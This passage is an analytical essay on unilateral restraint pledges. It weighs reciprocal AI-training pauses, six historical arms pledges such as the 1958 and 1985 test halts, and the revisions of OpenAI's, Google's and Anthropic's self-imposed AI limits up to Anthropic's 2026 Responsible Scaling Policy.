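Under GRIT, the initiator begins with steps small enough that it can survive having them exploited. If Alder stops for two weeks and Birch keeps training, Alder's lead falls from four months to three and a half. Alder can then wait to see whether Birch responds to the next invitation. A single six-month pause would have put Alder behind before it learned anything about Birch's intentions.

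The losses from small steps add up, however. In the earlier example, Cedar needed to see eight of them before it would match Alder. If each were a two-week pause and Cedar were four months behind, Alder would lose its whole lead just as Cedar became willing to stop. Shorter pauses would each use up less of Alder's lead, but an insincere company could make them more easily, so Cedar would want to see more of them.

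This kind of patience is less risky for states with nuclear weapons than for AI companies. As some critics of a unilateral AI pause point out, a country can give up many warheads and still deter an attack with the rest. A company that gives up its lead has no such protection, because rivals can then overtake it.

Bidgood cites Wheeler's (2018) objection that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a rival which cooperates on small matters will also cooperate when the stakes are higher. Birch might match several short pauses to draw Alder into a long one. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) identifies a related problem. Strict reciprocity can induce even hostile states to cooperate for a while, which makes their intentions harder to infer from their cooperation. If Birch knows that Alder will reward each matching step with a larger one, Birch's willingness to match is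 weaker evidence of good faith.

Alder can limit the damage by making each step only slightly larger than the last. Suppose it pauses for one week, then two, then four, and Birch matches each pause. If Alder then pauses for eight weeks and Birch secretly trains throughout, Birch gains eight weeks, more than the seven that both companies had spent pausing. If the pauses instead lasted one, two, three and four weeks, Birch would gain only four weeks by cheating on the fourth, after both had paused for six. Alder's lead would shrink to about three months, and it could still resume training ahead of Birch.

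## What happened to unilateral arms pledges between states

During the Cold War, three similar unilateral pledges to restrict nuclear testing drew different responses. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, the American government dismissed the halt but stopped its own tests seven months later. The United States made a narrower pledge in 1963, and the Soviet government signed a treaty within eight weeks. When the Soviet Union stopped testing again in 1985, the United States kept testing.

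The United States made three other pledges with no arrangement for inspection. It renounced biological weapons in 1969, gave up most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests.

The four views imply different outcomes in these cases. If promises that nobody can verify are worthless, the pledges without inspection should have changed nothing. If sacrifice makes a pledge persuasive, the pledge that gave up the most should have had the best reception. If the reception depends on the receiver's beliefs and interests, similar pledges should have fared differently with different governments. If going first works, patient restraint should eventually have won over even a suspicious rival.

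### The Soviet test halt of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests and called on the other two to do the same. *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and left the Soviet Union free to resume if the others continued.

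The first American statement objected that the promise offered no protection against cheating. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower focused on the timing. He found it peculiar that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests and now promised "in bold headlines" to stop. He wrote that the Soviets had added in "small type" that they might test again if the United States went ahead with a series announced long before.

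The objection was reasonable. Even a hostile government needs a few months after a series of tests to study the results, so the pledge was weak evidence of sincerity. Matching it at once would have required a much greater sacrifice from the United States, whose own test series, Hardtack, was about to begin.

However, Dulles, the secretary of state, had recently proposed an American announcement with the same defects. In *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles recorded that intelligence officials expected a Soviet halt to testing within two or three days and that he wanted Eisenhower to announce an American one first. Under his draft, the United States would finish its summer tests and then stop for two years. The draft also said the country could test underground if it needed to resume. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the deputy defence secretary and the chairman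 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed the proposal. Dulles was particularly struck by the Joint Chiefs chairman's warning that allies might think the United States had become frightened, and the group dropped the proposal.

Dulles privately regarded the Soviet halt as propaganda, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a guide to the State Department's published records. His disbelief was therefore probably sincere, and it fits his habit of assuming Soviet bad faith. But he became the leading advocate of matching the halt. The American press had treated it as a defeat for the United States, and Time quoted one newspaper as saying the country was now in "an extremely ugly position before world opinion".

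According to *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), Dulles told a group of advisers on 26 April that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms. Lewis Strauss, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, replied that the danger was nuclear war, not tests, and that the United States still needed to develop warheads for its missile defences. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, said the country would be ahead in warhead design after the Hardtack tests and questioned whether marginal improvements justified another five years of testing.

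One adviser, John McCloy, was willing to stop testing but preferred to do so through a separate American announcement rather than by accepting a Soviet proposal. His preference resembles the experiment in which Americans liked an arms plan less when they thought it was Gorbachev's, but McCloy also had a tactical reason. He feared that a summit that agreed only on nuclear tests would leave the division of Germany untouched. Another adviser warned that once the United States stopped testing, it would be difficult to resume.

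Eisenhower's letter had also invited Khrushchev to send technicians to study how to verify a test ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

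The Americans prepared for their halt much as the Soviet Union had prepared for its own. In July, Eisenhower was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add to the Hardtack test series any tests it really needed, as his secretary of state's assistant recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958). All three nuclear powers tested in September and October. The Soviet Union had resumed after about six months, as its announcement allowed, and it tested again after the negotiations opened.

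In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but he continued the American halt for the time being and invited the Soviet Union to join it. The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three powers tested again until September 1961. If Eisenhower had resumed testing immediately, the joint halt might have ended in its first week.

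This period counts against the strictest sceptics, because two hostile governments refrained from nuclear testing for almost three years without an agreed inspection system. They could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but underground tests were harder to identify. The US Air Force overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, so new American data made the Geneva experts seem too optimistic about identifying these tests. Secrecy delayed the correction for several years. Dulles worried that the Soviets would see the change in the American position as a breach of faith.

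A pause tends to be harder to keep for the side that thinks it is losing. Khrushchev ended the Soviet testing halt during a crisis over Berlin, when his own armed forces were pressing him to test. American listening equipment detected the first explosion almost immediately. A Soviet diplomat justified the decision by saying that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons and his own country only 70. Dulles had suspected a similar motive in autumn 1958 when, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, he passed on a theory that the Soviet government had lost interest in stopping tests after the Geneva discussions showed its scientists how far behind they were.

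### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

In a speech about peace at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

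The promise required little sacrifice. The United States had carried out a long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and it could continue testing underground. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that July that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the country keep testing without worrying about Soviet cheating. After the treaty came into force, the government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion over three decades. This was consistent with GRIT's rule that an initiator must be able to retaliate.

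Khrushchev could have dismissed Kennedy's offer for the reasons Eisenhower gave in 1958, since it came after a test series and left the United States free to resume. The main difference in timing was that about seven months had passed since the last American atmospheric test, instead of a few days. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. The CIA reported the next day that a Soviet official at an international organisation thought the speech had improved the prospects for a treaty. This was one person's opinion, and the official also wrongly expected the two sides to settle inspections easily.

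On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which left out the underground tests that had made inspections necessary. Negotiators from the three powers settled the text by late July, and their governments signed the treaty on 5 August. According to Russia Matters, a website on relations with Russia, both superpowers later announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material, without negotiating the details.

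The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these events the Kennedy experiment because he saw them as a test of whether gestures could reverse escalating hostility. In his account, Kennedy's speech began an exchange of small concessions. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming American broadcasts and withdrew its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen. The United States withdrew its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. Most of these moves had little military value, and neither side gave up anything it might later need.

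Etzioni thought the exchange slowed in the autumn partly because it had succeeded so well. People had begun to expect more agreements than the governments wanted to make, West Germany was objecting, and an American election was approaching. If he was right, a series of small steps can fail even when the rival reciprocates, because allies and voters may not tolerate the pace.

Other observers credit the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the superpowers close to war. Burr and Montford agree that it increased both sides' interest in a test ban. But the crisis can't explain the timing by itself. The United States had proposed versions of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting the idea until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not accept a single inspection beyond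 the two or three he had already offered.

Another explanation is the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which was close to testing its first nuclear weapon. A treaty would isolate the Chinese government if it refused to sign. During the negotiations in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would make it possible to call China to account. The British ambassador in Washington had predicted in June that a treaty would depend on how talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties went, and those talks went badly.

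Kennedy's speech also followed months of secret correspondence. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to the Moscow talks, and the editor Norman Cousins had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy therefore had good reason to expect a favourable response. His speech may have helped Khrushchev defend a treaty at home, but it can't have caused talks that were already arranged.

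Trust in the United States seems to have played little part in Khrushchev's decision to accept the test ban. At the Moscow talks he withdrew his earlier offers to allow inspections, because he still thought inspectors would be spies, and accepted a ban that each side could monitor from its own territory. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on verification, though the two sides could verify compliance only because the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The superpowers then moved their testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

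### Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. He planned to maintain the halt until the end of the year and invited the United States to join. Unlike Kennedy's offer, the halt covered underground tests, the only kind either country still conducted.

Time reported that the Reagan administration dismissed the proposal as a propaganda ploy, and the magazine itself called the halt "rather self-serving". But officials paid more attention after 5 December, when Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States also stopped testing. Soviet leaders had refused such access for decades.

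In March 1986 Gorbachev pledged not to test nuclear weapons until the next American test, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested again within weeks. The terms of his pledge then allowed Gorbachev to resume testing, but he extended the halt in May, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and again in August, until 1 January 1987. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a halt of almost 19 months. The United States had carried out more than twenty tests during that time.

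Gorbachev also let outsiders monitor the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. American scientists began recording in Kazakhstan in July and eventually ran three stations around the Soviet site there. Their instruments could pick up explosions too small for distant stations to identify with confidence. The Americans' independence did not last, because they had to switch off their equipment for Soviet explosions once testing resumed. Even so, the Soviet government had let foreigners work with seismometers near one of its most secret sites, which Khrushchev would have regarded as inviting espionage.

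American officials expressed the same suspicion in private as in public, so their doubts about Gorbachev's motives were probably sincere. FBIS (1986), a government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged in an internal analysis that August that Gorbachev's latest extension was meant mainly to encourage Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Records from the National Security Archive show that the head of the US arms control agency had called Gorbachev's broader disarmament plan of January 1986 "largely propaganda".

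But the government also gave reasons for refusing that would have applied even if Gorbachev had been completely sincere. When he extended the halt in August, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). In March the White House spokesman had called nuclear weapons an important part of deterrence for the foreseeable future.

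If the statements reflected what the government wanted, it was in neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. For example, it might have valued both sides testing at 2, neither side testing at 1, only the Soviet Union testing at 0, and testing while the Soviet Union held back at 3. A higher probability of Soviet restraint would then raise the expected payoff from testing, which would remain the better choice. There would be no trust threshold for Gorbachev to reach by offering more inspections or a longer halt.

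The halt had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for a year from all but the smallest nuclear tests. Its negotiators abandoned the measure in October, shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. In 1958, by contrast, public opinion had persuaded the government to stop testing. Eisenhower's scientists had told him that a halt would preserve an American lead, while Reagan's officials wanted tests for weapons they considered essential.

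### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By 1969, both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons. On 25 November of that year, President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing and producing them and would destroy its stocks. He did not make this conditional on what other countries did. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the biological weapons complex that the army had built, including a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah.

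Nixon gave up a large biological weapons programme but little military strength. Biological weapons act slowly, and the weather makes their effects hard to control. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Public criticism had made the programme a political burden.

Outsiders could see the US government destroy its biological weapons stocks and turn part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre, but they could not tell whether secret work continued elsewhere, since vaccine research uses many of the same organisms and methods as weapons work. The pledge led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, an international treaty that also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own weapons programme.

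Some Soviet officials apparently thought that Nixon's announcement was a deception. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) summarises a history by weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake by spreading false stories about a secret American programme. If so, one part of the American government gave Soviet officials reason to doubt a pledge made by another.

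The evidence for these beliefs is indirect. The Soviet military kept its records secret, and most of the available accounts come from scientists who worked in the civilian part of the programme, some of whom later defected. Officials may have justified the work to scientists by telling them that the Americans were cheating. Even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon, they might still have wanted a weapon that only they possessed. They would have built the same secret factories for either reason, so the case shows that a rival can exploit an unverifiable pledge, but it does not show that the Soviet Union did so out of mistrust.

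The United States largely kept its promise, but in 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the CIA had held on to about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, despite the president's order to destroy such stocks. The amount had little military importance, but the case shows that a leader can make a sincere pledge that part of the organisation doesn't carry out.

### The withdrawals of 1991

The 1991 exchange between Presidents Bush and Gorbachev is the hardest case for sceptics. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and land-based short-range nuclear missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for a treaty.

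Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, on 5 October, and went further in some respects, such as promising to stop nuclear testing for a year. Experts have called the exchange "the most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the nuclear arms race, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before making his own announcement, and Gorbachev telephoned back to describe the Soviet cuts. The two governments had signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July, after nine years of negotiation.

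Neither side could inspect the other's storage sites to confirm that it had destroyed the warheads, but neither wanted to keep many of these weapons. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so American artillery in Germany no longer faced the army it was meant to stop, and some of its shells would have landed in countries that were becoming friends of the United States. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also raised fears that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Both leaders benefited from moving the weapons to safer places quickly, and a treaty might not have been finished before the Soviet Union dissolved.

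Gorbachev needed less trust in Bush because the risk was low, which helps explain why he matched a pledge he could not verify. He would have lost little if Bush had secretly kept some artillery shells, because Soviet troops were already leaving Central Europe and both countries still had thousands of long-range weapons. Earlier Soviet concessions had also made it easier for Bush to think that Gorbachev would reciprocate.

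After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, President Yeltsin of Russia confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises. The United States carried out its withdrawals. Russia brought the tactical weapons back from the other former Soviet republics by mid-1992 and reported destroying many of them, but American officials have since accused it of failing to keep all its commitments. The lack of inspections did not prevent a response in 1991, but it has left outsiders with no agreed way to settle this dispute.

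### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this type and called on other countries to make the same commitment.

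The United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite with a missile, which it did from a ship in 2008. The pledge allowed it to keep the missile and to continue testing it, as long as it didn't hit a satellite. The pledge also didn't cover other ways of attacking satellites, such as jamming their signals. Because the United States relies heavily on satellites, it has a great deal to lose from debris, so the pledge would have appealed even to a government with no interest in disarmament.

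Radar and telescopes in several countries can track the debris from a collision in orbit, and early-warning satellites can detect the heat from a missile launch. A breach would therefore be obvious without inspectors, but outsiders can't see whether a country is preparing to break the pledge.

Canada joined in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others. By the end of 2023, after all European Union members had joined, 37 countries had made the commitment. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

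The pledge did less to restrain rivals than its number of supporters suggests. China, India and Russia, the only other states that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, did not join. Most of the 36 states that followed the United States had neither the means nor the intention to carry out the tests they gave up. Russia and China objected that the pledge left the United States free to develop anti-satellite weapons and that it favoured a country that had already finished its tests. Eisenhower had made much the same complaint about the Soviet Union in 1958. Russia and China preferred a wider treaty on weapons in space, which the United States criticised as unverifiable.

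No country carried out another destructive anti-satellite test between Russia's and the end of 2024. The pledge may have helped by making such tests less acceptable, but the record is too short to show this, because the four states together had carried out such tests only once every few years. China last destroyed a satellite in 2007, long before any country pledged not to.

### What the successful pledges had in common

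The table compares the six cases. "Main rival" means the Soviet Union or the United States, except in 2022, when it means Russia and China.

| Pledge | What the pledger gave up | What outsiders could see | How the main rival read it | Did the main rival match it? | Did the pledger keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt, 1958 | All nuclear tests, just after a series | Atmospheric tests, but not all underground ones | As propaganda | Yes, after seven months | For six months, then resumed as its terms allowed |
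| Kennedy's offer, 1963 | Atmospheric tests only | Any sizeable breach | As a welcome change | Yes, by treaty within eight weeks | Yes |
| Gorbachev's halt, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests for almost 19 months | Explosions, with seismic stations near the test site | As propaganda, and against American interests | No | Yes, through several extensions |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Biological weapons | Some closed sites, but not secret work | As a deception, according to later accounts | On paper only | Largely |
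| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Most tactical nuclear weapons | Little inside storage sites | As a welcome change | Yes, within eight days | Yes |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Any breach | As incomplete and self-serving | No, though 36 other states joined | Yes, to the end of 2024 |

The two pledges that rivals matched fastest, in 1963 and 1991, covered weapons or tests that neither side still valued highly. Rivals could match the successful pledges without giving up much. Khrushchev could continue testing underground, and Gorbachev had little use for nuclear artillery in countries that his army was leaving. The United States also gave up little in its pledges of 1969 and 2022, so low military value to the state making the pledge can't be enough. In those cases, the Soviet military wanted biological weapons, and Russia and China wanted ways to threaten American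 satellites.

This is a problem for a simple version of the costly-signal view, since the test halt that lasted longest and required the most sacrifice got the worst response. Supporters of the view can reply that the halt was evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity, but sincerity was not what Washington wanted from him. They can add that the halt may have contributed to the trust he gained later. That is plausible, but officials who still called his extensions propaganda a year into the halt had clearly not revised their opinions much.

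Kennedy and Bush also both dealt privately with the Soviet leader before they spoke in public, so he knew what was coming and had time to prepare a reply. Khrushchev's 1958 announcement instead put the Americans in an awkward position, and they spent the following week working out how to do the same to him. Eisenhower thought one proposal might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his discussion with Dulles. But contact is not sufficient either, since the United States went on testing after Reagan and Gorbachev met in November 1985, during the Soviet halt.

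Timing and visibility have less consistent effects. Governments criticised the pledges of 1958 and 2022 because they followed the pledger's own tests, but Kennedy's offer also followed a test series and was well received. Rival states did not match the easily visible restraint of 1985, but did match the largely invisible restraint of 1991. Visibility seems to matter more after a rival has responded. Neither superpower tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, and each could have detected a breach by the other, whereas the Soviet Union was able to break the biological weapons treaty for years without being caught.

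Matching therefore tracked the receiver's interests more closely than it tracked the size of the pledger's sacrifice, the presence of inspectors, or the receiver's belief in the pledger's sincerity. In 1958, the American government matched a pledge that it regarded as propaganda, because continuing to test threatened its alliances. The events of 1963 and 1991 give some support to going first, but in both years the rival responded to the first large step, so neither case tests whether a long series of small steps can win over a rival that ignores the first few.

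### What six chosen cases cannot prove

With only six cases, a pattern could easily be coincidence. Three of the pledges, in 1963, 1985 and 1991, came during high-level contact between the leaders, and the two that rivals quickly matched were both among these three. If contact had no effect on whether a rival responded quickly, this would still happen by chance one time in five, since 3 of the 15 possible pairs of cases fall within the contact group. Comparing several conditions makes it more likely that at least one will match the results by accident.

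The conditions also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. In 1991, the weapons had lost much of their value, the leaders were in close touch, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. Nobody can tell from that case alone whether Gorbachev would have responded if only two of these had been true.

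The cases are also not independent. Kennedy had seen the earlier halt collapse, which is one reason his government insisted on staying ready to resume. Reagan's officials knew that history too. The selection is uneven as well, because five of the six pledges were mainly between the same two nuclear powers, and all six were important enough for historians or journalists to write about. Historians and journalists rarely record small pledges that a rival ignored.

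Leaders also choose when to make a pledge. Kennedy and Bush may have succeeded because they waited until the rival was ready. If so, a leader who made the same pledge at a worse time would be disappointed. To separate the effect of a pledge from that of good timing, historians would need to compare it with pledges leaders considered but never made. Dulles's proposal of March 1958 is one of the few on record. If Eisenhower had announced it before Khrushchev spoke, the Soviet Union would have had to decide how to respond to an American promise to stop nuclear testing only after that summer's tests.

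## Why AI developers limit themselves, and whether they keep to it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a limit on their own AI work between 2018 and 2023 without first getting a rival to agree to the same. By early 2026 Google and Anthropic had withdrawn theirs. OpenAI never formally withdrew its promise, but soon left it out of a new statement of principles. The companies mostly changed their pledges before keeping them required much sacrifice, so they have revised them more than they have openly broken them.

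### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that came close to artificial general intelligence, but only if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and that it would settle the details case by case. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would not be enough.

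The legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI never defined a "safety-conscious" project or what counts as "close". OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does.

The promise was still useful to OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company cited it and a cap on shareholders' returns as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. OpenAI later restructured into a for-profit company and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. It also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

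In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that no longer mention stepping aside for another project, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted how strongly they emphasise economic benefits. But the 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so outsiders can't tell whether the company considers itself bound by it.

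### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract, and then its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The pledge had no expiry date and did not depend on what rivals did.

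Google may have lost some business because of the pledge. That October it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. By the end of 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to US defence work or joined defence partnerships, so Google's restraint was no longer keeping much AI out of military hands. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't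 rule out any particular use.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels governments use for handling dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements.

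Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give warning while the model's effective compute was still a sixfold increase short of the danger point. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it and analyse the risk.

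Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

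In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British government proposals, Anthropic described its rules as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, and weakened parts of it well before 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a new clause, summarised in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from all such systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

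In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May it decided that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that users who bypassed a model's safeguards were a more likely danger than employees who stole the model. It first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

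OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

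| Policy | What the company promised | When rivals' conduct could change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause if safeguards were not ready | Only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | To put safeguards in place for dangerous capabilities | If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
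| Anthropic, February 2026 | To keep existing safeguards, and to delay only in two situations | In both situations, the delay depends on where rivals stand |

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Slashdot reports that Amodei and the board approved it unanimously. According to the policy, the company would keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it now presented its more ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

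Anthropic would delay development in only two situations. Both involve highly capable models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then delay until it could make the argument too.

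Anthropic's first promise lasts only as long as its lead. In the earlier example of a time-inconsistent pause, Birch expected Alder to hold back only while Alder was ahead, however many months Alder announced. Anthropic has therefore promised roughly what a sceptical rival would have predicted anyway, so the promise is easier to believe than the old one but gives a rival less reason to change its plans. The second promise is conditional, and a single careless competitor can cancel it.

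Anthropic made a version of the futility argument in the policy itself, writing that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

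Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the same day. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

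Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked out of reach. RAND, a research organisation, had said it was "currently not possible" to meet a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be secure against state-backed hackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone in such uncertain conditions, it would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

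Karnofsky also argued that the promise was distorting the company's work. Employees could spend their time satisfying the letter of a rule instead of reducing risk, and the prospect of a very costly pause put pressure on risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain the second problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. If a company has to pause when it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to admit it.

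Karnofsky's account differs in part from the company's official one. The company blamed a collective action problem, in which each actor does what suits it and all end up worse off. Karnofsky wrote that he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and didn't find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. He said the change mainly corrected design flaws. If he is right, a better agreement among companies would not have preserved the promise.

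### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to it, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund consider the clause on rivals an escape clause that made every commitment conditional in principle. That is true of the policy after October 2024, but the 2023 version had only the emergency exception.

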